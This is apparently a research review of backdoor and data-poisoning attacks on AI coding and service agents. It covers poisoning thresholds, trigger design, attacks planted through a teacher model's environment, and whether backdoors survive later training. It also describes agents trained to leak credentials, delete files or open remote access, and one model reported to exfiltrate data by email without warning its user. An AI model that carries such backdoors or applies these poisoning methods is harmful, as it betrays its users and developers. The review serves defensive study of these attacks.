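### Three ways into an agent's training data

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried more deliberately to hold the attacker's goal constant. The team, led from the software company ServiceNow, released the paper that October, has since revised it, and presented it at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026. They tested agents that handle customer service requests and navigate websites, so the success rates were not measured on code models. The study is relevant because coding agents also learn from recorded sessions and often start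 from someone else's checkpoint.

The three attackers in the study gain access at different points, but they have the same goal and the same basic knowledge. Each wants to plant a backdoor that makes the agent send private user information to the attacker's server when a trigger appears in something the agent reads, and do its job normally otherwise. Each knows what the agent's input looks like and which actions it can take, but not the weights or the details of the victim's training run.

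The data contributor poses as a provider of recorded sessions and supplies a small share of the ones the developer uses for fine-tuning. The model supplier releases a checkpoint that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data that the supplier never sees.

The third attacker has no access to the dataset or the model. Instead of paying people to demonstrate tasks, many developers now have a strong "teacher" model attempt them and train a smaller "student" model on recordings of its sessions. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher happens to use and plants instructions in it. If the teacher follows them, its harmful action becomes part of the recording, and the developer trains the student to imitate it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. It begins as an indirect prompt injection and becomes data poisoning when the developer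 trains on the recording.

The tests used two established benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools, and the team used its 115 retail and 25 airline test tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on realistic websites. For every attacker, the team recorded the share of tasks in which the agent sent data to the attacker (the ASR) and the share in which it completed the user's request. The main models attacked were Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

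| Attacker | Control | Poisoning | ASR on τ-Bench | ASR on WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some of the recorded sessions | 2.5% (τ-Bench), 1% (WebArena) | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Model supplier | Weights until release | 50% (τ-Bench), 25% (WebArena), followed by clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% |
| Environment attacker | A tool's output or a web page | 5% (τ-Bench), 2.3% (WebArena) | 100% | 91.7% |

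For the data contributor, the team varied the amount of poison to find how much the attack needed. On τ-Bench, where the developer had 4,000 clean sessions, 40 poisoned sessions had no effect, 80 gave an ASR of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. The jump between 80 and 100 may be partly luck if each figure comes from a single training run, but the attack clearly went from useless to reliable somewhere around 100 sessions. On WebArena, with about 45,000 clean examples, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225. The two thresholds are in different units, since a poisoned example is a whole session in τ-Bench but a single step in WebArena, pairing one view of a page with one action.

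To imitate a model supplier, the team took models that it had already poisoned heavily and fine-tuned them on clean data. On τ-Bench, it used up to 5,000 examples, of which only 70 were airline sessions like those in the test and the rest were general examples of tool use. On WebArena, it used the original training data with all the poison removed, which ought to be a harder test for the backdoor. The backdoor survived in both cases. The τ-Bench result calls for some caution because each adjustment to the weights during the clean training was about a tenth as large as in the poisoning run, and the model went through the data twice instead of five times. There is no sign of such a difference in the WebArena runs, where the ASR was still 100%.

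Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. The team took a Qwen model trained with 5% poisoned sessions and ran three rounds on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding the model only for completing them. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the model never took the harmful action and could not be penalised for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, the reward might not have discouraged the harmful action, because the model could leak the customer's data and still finish the task.

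For the environment attacker, 200 of the 4,000 recorded sessions on τ-Bench ended up poisoned. On WebArena, 1,242 of about 54,000 were poisoned, after the pipeline's quality checks had discarded sessions that made little sense. The planted instructions also served as the trigger in the final test, so the student may have been responding to an ordinary prompt injection, as the teacher had. Without poisoned training, the student followed the same instructions 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Poisoned training raised these rates to 100% and 91.7%, increases of about 83 and 51 points. A substantial part of the WebArena result in the table therefore comes from a weakness that the student already had.

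Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned models match clean ones on ordinary work, so a developer who checks only task success would not notice the poisoning. Their detailed τ-Bench results for the data contributor fit this claim a little less well. Cleanly fine-tuned models completed 36.8% of retail tasks (3 billion parameters) and 41.7% (7 billion). Six poisoned models, three of each size, all scored lower, by between 2.3 and 7.2 points. No single gap is much larger than chance could produce, and the three models of each size share one clean baseline, which may itself have scored high by chance. A developer would also usually have no cleanly fine-tuned model to compare with. Every poisoned model would look like an improvement over the original model before fine-tuning, which completed 22.6% of the tasks in the larger size.

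### How comparable are the three agent attacks?

A common protocol removes some of the doubts about EvilInstructCoder. All three attackers have the same goal, so a difference in ASR can't arise because one seeks harmful output on every request and another only after a trigger. Judging is also simpler because an attack counts as successful if the agent contacts the attacker's address, which software can check without another model.

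The most closely matched comparison is between the data contributor and the environment attacker on τ-Bench. Both attackers got 200 poisoned sessions into a dataset of about 4,000 and targeted the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both attacks were tested on the same 115 retail tasks. The attack success rate was 99.7% for the contributor and 100% for the environment attacker. Once the poisoned sessions are in the dataset, it seems to matter little whether a contributor submitted them or a deceived teacher model produced them.

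But a contributor decides how many sessions to submit, and an environment attacker can only hope. If a developer records N sessions, the number of poisoned ones is roughly

m = N × v × c × s,

where v is the share of sessions that reach the attacker's page, c is the share of those in which the teacher obeys, and s is the share of the resulting recordings that survive the developer's quality checks. Suppose that Brindle records 4,000 sessions of its own, that 2% of them open a stranger's page, that the teacher obeys half the time and that 80% of those recordings survive. The stranger ends up with 32 poisoned sessions. In the τ-Bench experiment, a contributor with 40 got nowhere. The success rates in the study begin from a point that an actual environment attacker might never reach.

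The near-perfect scores (97%, 99% and 100%) show that all three attacks can work, but they also make it hard to tell which attacker has an easier time. Tests at lower poisoning rates would be more informative, but the team looked for a threshold only for the data contributor.

The model supplier is the hardest attacker to compare with the other two, because its checkpoint was trained on data that was 50% or 25% poisoned, at least ten times their shares in the table. A supplier could realistically poison that much data, but the results cannot show whether a lightly poisoned checkpoint would survive clean training equally well. As in EvilInstructCoder, the most powerful attacker did nothing during training except add more poisoned data.

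On τ-Bench, the team also tested the attacks on different tasks. It used retail tasks for the two attackers who poisoned retail sessions, but airline tasks for the supplier's model, which the victim had fine-tuned for airline work. After training with 5% poisoned retail sessions, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 99.7% of retail tasks but only 82.1% of airline tasks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 47.0% and 1.0%. Changing the subject of the tasks can therefore make an attack much less effective, even when the attacker's access stays the same.

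Small changes to the goal also have a large effect here. In one WebArena experiment, the contributor wanted the agent to open the attacker's website instead of leaking data. At the same 5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was 69%, compared with 91 to 98% for leaking data, and the agents completed only 5% of their tasks because the visit interrupted their work. The form of the trigger mattered even more, as two triggers of the same length, also at a 5% rate, produced ASRs of 98.2% and 8.4%.

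Every ASR in the study is conditional on the agent encountering the trigger. In ordinary use, the share of tasks that end in a leak would be about q × ASR, where q is the share of tasks in which the trigger appears. If a contributor gets a backdoor with a 99% ASR into Brindle's agent, but the trigger appears in one task out of 10,000, a leak would occur about once in 10,000 tasks.

The environment attacker can more easily expose the finished agent to the trigger, because the page that misled the teacher during recording can stay online and the agent may visit it again. Someone who only donates sessions needs another way to present the trigger. The usual ranking of contributors above indirect attackers therefore does not hold here, unless the contributor also controls such a page or tool.

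## What can an attacker do who trains and publishes the model?

Someone who trains and publishes a model can poison as much of the training data as they like, test the result in private and release it only once it works. After release, they depend on the victim, who must choose that model and run it in software the backdoor works with, and who may also train it further. Two papers from late 2026 measure how well backdoors in coding agents survive these steps, one when the victim uses the checkpoint as published and the other when the victim trains it first.

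### The victim uses the checkpoint as published

The attacker in *Kerkoporta*, a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Microsoft, is a model supplier who controls the fine-tuning but nothing after release. The supplier starts from someone else's open model and can study even closed-source agent programs by running them. The trigger must appear in something the agent reads, such as a project file.

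The team attacked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Both are small enough to run on ordinary computers, which makes them attractive to download. The tests used three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. Each backdoor was designed to either delete the agent's working files, leak the commands the user types, or give the attacker remote access to the computer. An attack counted as a success only if the harmful command ran and had its intended effect.

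The researchers tested the backdoors in familiar and unfamiliar settings. The familiar tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks but were not used in training. For the unfamiliar setting, the researchers planted the trigger in five widely used GitHub projects and gave the agent harmless tasks in them.

| Poisoning rate | ASR on familiar tasks | ASR on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
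| Up to 10% | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

(All results are for Claude Code. The ranges cover both models and all three harms, except that the team tested the lowest rates only for leaking commands. The rates compare poisoned sessions with clean ones, which makes them higher than a share of the whole dataset would be.)

On familiar tasks, the backdoor looks about equally effective at 25% and 50%, but tests on unfamiliar projects show that many of the models trained at 25% had learned something narrower than the attacker wanted. Since the attacker cannot choose the victim's projects, the right-hand column is the better guide to what would happen after release.

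The clean data contained about 2,400 recorded sessions, so a rate of 25% means roughly 600 poisoned sessions and 10% roughly 240. The stranger who contributed 50 examples to the dataset used by Brindle, the invented invoicing firm, would have trouble getting 600 sessions into it, but a supplier can make as many as they like because nobody else sees the data. Full control therefore matters more here than in Scenario A of EvilInstructCoder, where the attacker used that control only to add more of the same poison. The zero results at 10% come from one method, one harm and one dataset size, so they don't prove that a smaller attack would fail.

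The high success rates are also more realistic for a supplier than for a data contributor. A supplier can test the attack on a checkpoint before release and withhold the checkpoint if the attack fails, while a contributor gets only one attempt, in a training run they cannot see.

Without the trigger, the harmful command never appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, harm and rate. In the remaining one, the 9B model trained at the 50% rate to open remote access, the command appeared in 5% of trials on average. All of these cases came from one of the five projects, where it appeared in a quarter of the trials, so a developer working on that project would have had a fair chance of seeing the attack without the trigger. The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to attack than the smaller one.

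### What happens to ordinary coding ability

A supplier also has to offer a model that people want. *Kerkoporta* measured each model before and after planting the backdoor that leaks commands, using two benchmarks: TerminalBench-Lite, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from GitHub projects. It then gave the backdoored models a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks and measured them again.

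| Model and benchmark | Before the attack | With the backdoor | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The extra training had almost no effect on the backdoor. On unfamiliar projects, its success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to 83.8% for the 9B model.

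The team concludes that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost ability, and that a backdoored model can even beat the clean one, which would give victims a reason to adopt it. The 4B results support this, but the 9B results do so only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded. Without those runs, the final 9B model scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3% for the clean model, and 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2%. With them included, it was still 4 and 7 points worse than before the attack. For a user, an agent that runs out of time has failed, and excluding such runs may also make a slow model look better than it is, because the tasks it fails to finish are probably the harder ones.

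Brindle could run the same comparison, since the original Qwen models are public. A fine-tuned version that scored 7 points lower than the original would be a poor choice whatever the reason, but Brindle could not conclude from the drop that someone had sabotaged it. *Kerkoporta* cites other work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points. Many honest fine-tuned models may therefore look just as bad.

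### The victim uses a different agent program

A backdoor trained for one agent program may not work in another, because each program has its own command format. The poisoned sessions in *Kerkoporta* followed Claude Code's format. *Kerkoporta* also tested the checkpoints poisoned at the 50% rate, without further adaptation, in the two other programs.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
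| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Pi issues commands in much the same way as Claude Code, but Codex issues them differently, which probably explains why the success rate fell furthest under Codex. The averages don't show how widely results varied between projects. The backdoor worked well in every program for some projects, while for others its success rate collapsed under Codex.

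The team also built versions that work in only one program. Their success rates were 62.8% (4B) and 95.0% (9B) in the target program but zero in Pi, even with the trigger present. If Brindle tested such a checkpoint in one agent program and then used it in another, the test could come back clean even though the checkpoint was unsafe. The restriction had a drawback for the attacker, since the 9B version also produced the harmful command in 1 to 5% of trials without the trigger.

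### The victim trains the checkpoint further

Many developers would train a downloaded model further before using it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. In their study, the attacker who supplies the model knows what kind of work the developer wants it for and which agent program the developer will use, but never sees the developer's training data. The attacker can also place the backdoor's trigger somewhere the agent may read it, such as a project file. The developer controls all training after release and does not suspect an attack.

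The team planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's code models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to issue a command that sent the user's stored credentials to the attacker. Acting as the developer, the team then fine-tuned each model on clean recorded sessions, drawn from a set of 5,000 in which an agent had solved its task, and then applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks. The team tested each model by giving it 100 partly finished sessions that contained the trigger and checking whether its next step was the harmful command.

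| Model | ASR at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. With 100 test sessions, each one-point change in the last column is a single session, and a measured 20% could reflect a true rate between about 13% and 29%.

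In a second test, the trigger appeared as early as possible in the session. After fine-tuning, the rates were lower still, at 0%, 2% and 6% for the 3B, 7B and 30B models. Reinforcement learning then raised the 30B model's rate to 12%. That increase of six sessions out of 100 could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't yet know whether such increases would happen again or what causes them.

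One 7B model, which the researchers had deliberately prepared to withstand later training, kept a success rate of 74% after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning probably differ in their effects because they correct different things. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards somebody else's example at every step of a session, which can change its behaviour broadly. Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what the model already does on the tasks it receives, so the reward cannot discourage a harmful action that those tasks never trigger, as in the reinforcement learning test in *Malice in Agentland*. The *Kerkoporta* results fit this explanation, since reinforcement learning improved the 4B model's coding without weakening its backdoor. Zhan and colleagues also point to the earlier *Sleeper Agents* study, in which backdoors that made models write insecure code survived reinforcement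 learning intended to make the models safer.

It is harder to predict how far fine-tuning will weaken a backdoor. The backdoored base model in *Malice in Agentland* kept a success rate above 90% after clean fine-tuning, whereas these three fell to 20% or less. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks, models and amount of training differed. For the 7B model, Zhan and colleagues found that more fine-tuning on the same data could reduce the success rate further but did not bring it to zero. The rate also rose and fell during this training, so a developer who stopped at a different point might have ended up with a noticeably better or worse result.

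Even a low rate can matter if the agent meets the trigger more than once. If each encounter succeeds with probability a, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in k encounters is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

At a = 7%, ten encounters give a 52% chance that the agent sends out the credentials at least once. At 2%, 35 encounters give about the same chance. Real encounters are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that doesn't respond to the trigger in a file often won't respond when it opens that file again. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk from opening a single file repeatedly and is more accurate for many different files.

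None of the models issued the harmful command in the 100 matching sessions without the trigger, at any point the team checked during reinforcement learning. The false-trigger rate could still be as high as about 3%, and false triggers at that rate would soon show up in an agent that takes thousands of steps a day.

### Would anyone want these models?

A buyer could have noticed that something was wrong with the 30B model by comparing it with the original, which is free to download. The original solved 33.7% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub problems. The backdoored version solved 6.7%, and 4.7% after further training.

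By contrast, the smaller 3B and 7B models solved none of the tasks in their original versions, but 2.7% and 4.3% once backdoored. A buyer who didn't know about the attack might have thought the supplier had improved them. Even after all the developer's training, they solved only 6.7% and 9.0%, far too few for a firm to rely on them.

The persistence study therefore has no model that a developer would be likely to both choose and deploy. Its finding that a backdoor can survive further training still stands, but the size of the effect in a capable agent is uncertain. The *Kerkoporta* models are much closer to something people would use, but the team did not put them through a victim's fine-tuning; the attacker did the reinforcement learning in that study. The persistence study also did not test the backdoor on projects from a different source. Its training and test sessions all came from one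 public collection, with separate tasks but some of the same projects, so its tests are more like the *Kerkoporta* tests on familiar projects. The backdoor might have survived less well on unfamiliar ones.

Brindle's own fine-tuning therefore offers some protection against a bad checkpoint, but nobody can say how much. If Brindle skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, it should expect almost no protection.

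### Full control is cheap

An attacker can get full control over a model without a large company's resources. *Kerkoporta* used one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) for fine-tuning and four for reinforcement learning. Two demonstrations from July 2026 cost even less.

The better documented of the two is by Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same behaviour in five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The models were meant to repair security flaws as normal but add one harmless marker line whenever the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The work used one GPU, took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model, and cost about $30.

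Each model then received 941 repair tasks. All five added the marker in every one of the 613 kernel tasks and in none of the 328 others, and they made the correct repair every time. The victim triggers this kind of attack by working on the chosen project, so nobody has to plant a trigger.

These results look stronger than those in *Kerkoporta*, but the test was easier. Each task required one repair and supplied the faulty code, so the model did not have to navigate a project over many steps. Mada held back four kernel files from training, which shows that the models had not simply memorised file names, but the test tasks all fell into the same categories as the training examples. Every model, including the 8B one, got a perfect repair score, which suggests that the repairs were not very hard. AISLE sells a product for using open models securely, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise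 the danger, although the post discloses what the marker does and how the tests worked.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and security advocate at the code-security company Semgrep, gave the other demonstration (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). Her attack cost under $100 and took about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). The fullest account is a Russian news story, Antipov's *Доверяете код от искусственного интеллекта* (2026). It reports that she first taught a model a new coding style, which the model kept using even when told to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The model also produced the flaw when given new requests and unfamiliar subjects, and she found larger models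 easier to change than smaller ones.

Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger and says the flaw appears regularly. It may be closer to poisoning without a trigger, which a user could find by checking the model's ordinary output. The story gives no success rate and doesn't name the models, so it is evidence about cost and little else. Ten examples is far fewer than the 600 sessions in *Kerkoporta*, but the poisoning rate makes the difference less impressive. If those ten were the whole dataset, every training example was poisoned, which only someone who controls the training can arrange.

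The same story mentions a model built by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at a company called Origin. While working on drug-development tasks, the model stole data and sent it out through an email tool without warning the user. As in Mada's demonstration, the subject of the work triggered the behaviour, rather than an instruction in a web page or document that the model had read.

Some attacks need no training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears and requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The attacker would need access to the weights but no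 poisoned dataset. Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents could identify the unusual edits, so a change this small may be easy to make but still leave traces.

### The victim has to choose the model

All these costs are for tampering with a copy that the attacker already holds. The harder part is getting a victim to use it. If N people run the checkpoint in a coding agent, a share q of them encounter the trigger, and the attack then succeeds at rate a, the expected number of successful attacks is about

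N × q × a.

Suppose that 1,000 people run the backdoored model and 1% of them open a project containing the trigger. At a success rate of 90%, the attacker can expect nine victims. If everyone uses an agent program that lowers the rate to 37%, the attacker can expect about four. If they all fine-tune the model first and the rate falls to 7%, the expected number is less than one. Improving the backdoor can only raise the success rate, so an unknown publisher whose model attracts ten users gains very little from doing so.

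Companies build on checkpoints from other developers, and Zhan and colleagues give Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as a real example of the route their attacker would use. They also cite WebRL, a research project that used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn Meta's Llama models into web-browsing agents. In both cases the weights came from a prominent developer, so the examples are weak evidence that a firm would take a checkpoint from someone it had never heard of.

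The case for treating unknown publishers as a threat rests more on how easily users can now swap models. Open models compete with closed ones on agent tasks, and agent programs offer their tools in standard formats, so a user can replace the model and keep everything else. *Kerkoporta* argues that this makes it practical to run fine-tuned models published by other users. Mada adds that teams connect downloaded models and adapters to their code review and patching systems after looking at some sample output. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves, so its publisher doesn't have to distribute a whole model. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither includes a count of the firms that use a stranger's checkpoint for serious work.

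The attacker's task depends on the publisher's reputation. An unknown publisher can tamper freely but must attract users, perhaps by offering a version that is smaller, faster or better at a particular job. A well-known developer already has users and would risk its whole business if someone discovered the sabotage. An employee or intruder at such a developer could reach those users without the company's consent, but would first need access to the weights or the training process. A $30 experiment on a downloaded copy does not measure how hard it would be to get that access.

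A model may also inherit a backdoor from an earlier one. If Brindle downloads a fine-tuned model from an honest publisher, that publisher may have started from a compromised checkpoint. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this to computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 account of how a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, could secretly add a backdoor to the programs it produced, including later versions of itself. Nobody would find the backdoor by reading the source code. The comparison is useful for tracing where a model came from, but it overstates how well the backdoor would last, because Thompson's compiler reinserts its backdoor in each new version, while a model's backdoor has to survive each round of training without being reinserted.

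Brindle would have even fewer defences if it rented a finished model from a dishonest company instead of downloading one. It could still test the model's answers, but it could not compare the weights with an original, fine-tune away a hidden behaviour or tell whether the company had changed the model.

### No confirmed case so far

Nobody has publicly documented a confirmed case in which an attacker planted a backdoor in a code model's weights and used it against real users. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Semgrep sells code security and has no obvious reason to play down such a threat, which makes its statement more credible. PoisonGPT, which Mada cites as evidence that the attack has "already happened in the wild", was a demonstration and not an attack on anyone. Researchers uploaded a model with a planted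 falsehood to a public hub, which showed that someone could publish a tampered model that looked legitimate.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post from 12 November 2026, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Three of the five people named on the post also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two should not count as independent warnings.

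Real attackers have reached the users of coding agents by other means. Less than two weeks earlier, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analysed an editor extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding tool and set up lasting access to the user's computer through SSH, a standard system for remote login. ("Backdoor" has its older meaning here, a hidden way into a computer, and the attack did not involve the model's weights.) An attacker who can persuade a developer to install an extension gets access immediately, without having to wait for a trigger or hope that the victim skips fine-tuning. That may be one reason why no attack through weights is publicly known.

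Another possible reason is that nobody has noticed one. Banerjee, writing about sabotage for the compute policy team at the research institute IAPS, points out that the most successful operations are those the public never hears about. Victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to publicize the attack. Weights also make poor evidence because, as Semgrep stresses, investigators cannot reverse-engineer them as they can a malicious program. If Brindle found that its agent had leaked a password, it would probably suspect a prompt injection or a stolen login long before it suspected the checkpoint.

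## How much can an attacker do with only part of the fine-tuning data?

A data contributor writes some of the training examples but controls nothing else about the training. Researchers have still planted backdoors in small code models with 20 or fewer examples, but the same kind of attack has failed completely when the victim used a different, equally ordinary training setting.

### What the contributor controls

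Sun and colleagues give the clearest model in *PoisonForge*, where the attacker can insert a few requests and responses into an otherwise clean dataset and do nothing else. This leaves open whether a contributor can alter existing examples as well as add new ones. For 50 examples in a dataset of about 5,000, the poisoning rate is roughly 1% either way, but altering examples also removes clean ones that would have taught the model correct behaviour. Altering also requires more access. The stranger who contributes to Brindle's dataset can only add examples, while a curator who repackages a dataset, like the attacker in Scenario B of EvilInstructCoder, can do both.

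A data contributor can add or alter a limited number of fine-tuning examples. The contributor knows only what is public, which normally excludes the victim's choice of model and training settings, and does not control the base weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the prompts that the finished model receives. Someone who can also send the model a trigger, for example in a pull request, has extra access that the threat model should state separately.

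### The first attacks on code completion

Research on this attacker began with autocompletion, the code editor feature that suggests what to type next. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tried to make two completion models suggest insecure options wherever a programmer must make a security choice, such as how to encrypt data. They considered one attacker who could fine-tune the model directly and a weaker one who could only add files to the public repositories that the developer trained on. The weaker attacker did not need to know the model's exact design.

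Neither attacker could change the completion tool or its inputs afterwards. They could not rely on an unusual word appearing in a stranger's code, so they had to use code that programmers would write anyway as the trigger for the bad suggestion.

After direct fine-tuning, a model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a 100% chance of putting an insecure encryption mode first, up from 0%. When the attack targeted a single project, the chance rose to 73% in that project's files and stayed close to zero elsewhere. Poisoning the data alone also worked, but these figures are for an attacker who trains the model.

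Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, moved on to models that write several lines at a time. Their attacker can manipulate part of the code that a developer downloads for fine-tuning and does not need to know the model's architecture. In the earlier attack, the poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain view, where a security scanner could find it. Aghakhani and colleagues showed that poisoned examples need not look insecure. (A later attack, covered in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), does use examples with vulnerable code but needs no trigger.)

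The team fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. It tried four kinds of security flaw and tested each on 40 unseen pieces of code. A test counted as a success if at least one of the model's ten suggestions contained the flaw the attacker wanted. The average success rate was 41.9% with visibly insecure poisoned examples and 20.4%, about half as high, with the best-hidden ones. Before poisoning, the model already produced two of the four flaws, for an average success rate of about 4%.

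The 160 poisoned files came from ten originals, each copied 16 times. For the attack with visibly insecure code, the copies were identical, so a developer who removed duplicates would have been left with ten poisoned files. Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates from their own collection before adding the poison. Their results therefore apply more to a contributor whose examples go straight into training than to one whose files a developer cleans first.

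### Triggers that the victim supplies

A contributor cannot write the victim's prompts, so a trigger that developers supply unknowingly would be especially useful. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the formatting style of the developer's existing code as the trigger. Many projects format all their code automatically, so a developer who used the chosen style would include the trigger in almost every request. In the paper's review of 100 popular Python projects, 68% required contributors to follow some style.

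The attacker in this study is a model supplier rather than a data contributor. About half of the roughly 20,000 examples used to plant the first weakness in the table below were poisoned, far more than an outsider could expect to contribute. The success rates are therefore evidence about the trigger, not about what a contributor could achieve. They are for a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and each is the share of completions that a security scanner flagged for the chosen weakness.

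| Weakness and test code | Original model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input checking, relevant real code | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Poor input checking, random real code | 0.3% | 46.8% | 1.4% |
| SQL injection, machine-written code | 10.4% | 67.2% | 25.3% |
| SQL injection, relevant real code | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |
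| SQL injection, random real code | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

(SQL injection is a flaw that lets an outsider slip commands into a database query.)

With the trigger present, the original model wrote the flaw in 10.4% of cases and the poisoned model in 67.2%. Without the trigger, the poisoned model still wrote it in 25.3% of cases, so the trigger itself accounts for about 42 percentage points. That test used machine-written code similar to the training data. On real code the rate was 35.3%, and on randomly chosen real code it was close to zero, probably because most programs contain no database query where the flaw could appear.

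The models also became worse at ordinary coding. The original solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems, while the version with the input-checking flaw solved 80.0% and the one with the SQL flaw solved 73.8%. A common trigger also makes the attack easier to discover, because anyone who tests the model on code in that style will see the flaw.

One failed attempt suggests a contributor would struggle to copy this attack. When Tran and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with more than 100,000 ordinary ones and trained on everything together, the model behaved much like the original. They needed control over what the model trained on and when, which a contributor does not have. About a fifth of the ordinary examples were in the trigger style, so most of the examples containing the trigger were probably harmless. If a contributor picks a common feature as the trigger, the clean examples that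 share it will counteract the poisoned ones.

### The victim's settings can make or break the attack

The training method made a large difference in *PoisonForge*. The average ASR was 43.1% when Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poisoned examples. However, they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA (0.0001 instead of 0.00001), which made each adjustment larger and might explain much of the gap. Training the model to predict the requests as well as the responses also lowered the ASR, from 38.6% to 17.7%.

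The average ASR also varied by task, from 38.8% for poems to 22.0% and 12.3% for the other two writing tasks. All three tests favored the attacker because the clean training data contained no examples of the targeted task. Every poem in the poem test's training data, for example, was poisoned. A real dataset might include hundreds of clean examples of the same task, which would compete with the poisoned ones.

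Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, studied models that summarise code. A backdoored model might describe a dangerous change as harmless and lead a reviewer to approve it. The attacker could manipulate training data but had no access to the model's architecture or the training process. The team fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, on Java functions and their descriptions. An attack succeeded if the model produced the attacker's chosen sentence instead of a summary of the code.

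In a training set of 10,000 functions, one poisoned example had no effect. In all but one combination of model and trigger, the success rate rose from zero to more than 80% as the number of poisoned examples increased from three to nine.

Those results depended on a batch size of one, meaning that the training software adjusted the weights after every example. At a batch size of 32, each adjustment is based on 32 examples, so a poisoned example is combined with 31 others that are nearly all clean. With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of one to under 5% at 32.

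Less training may explain some of this fall. Ten passes through 10,000 examples update the model 100,000 times at a batch size of one but only about 3,100 times at 32. PLBART had clearly learned too little at the larger batch size, since its score for ordinary summaries dropped from 18.3 to 2.7. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17, compared with about 19 normally, so poor training probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

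More training sometimes made attacks less successful. With five poisoned examples, one CodeT5+ backdoor worked more than 90% of the time after four passes through the data, but only about 25% of the time after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model eventually memorised the individual examples instead of the pattern they shared. Aghakhani and colleagues saw a similar decline for one flaw, with the visible attack's success rate falling from 72.5% after two passes to 45% after ten.

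The finished model's settings can also affect whether an attack succeeds. A higher temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, roughly halved the success rate of some weak backdoors in CodeT5, but it made almost no difference once at least 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

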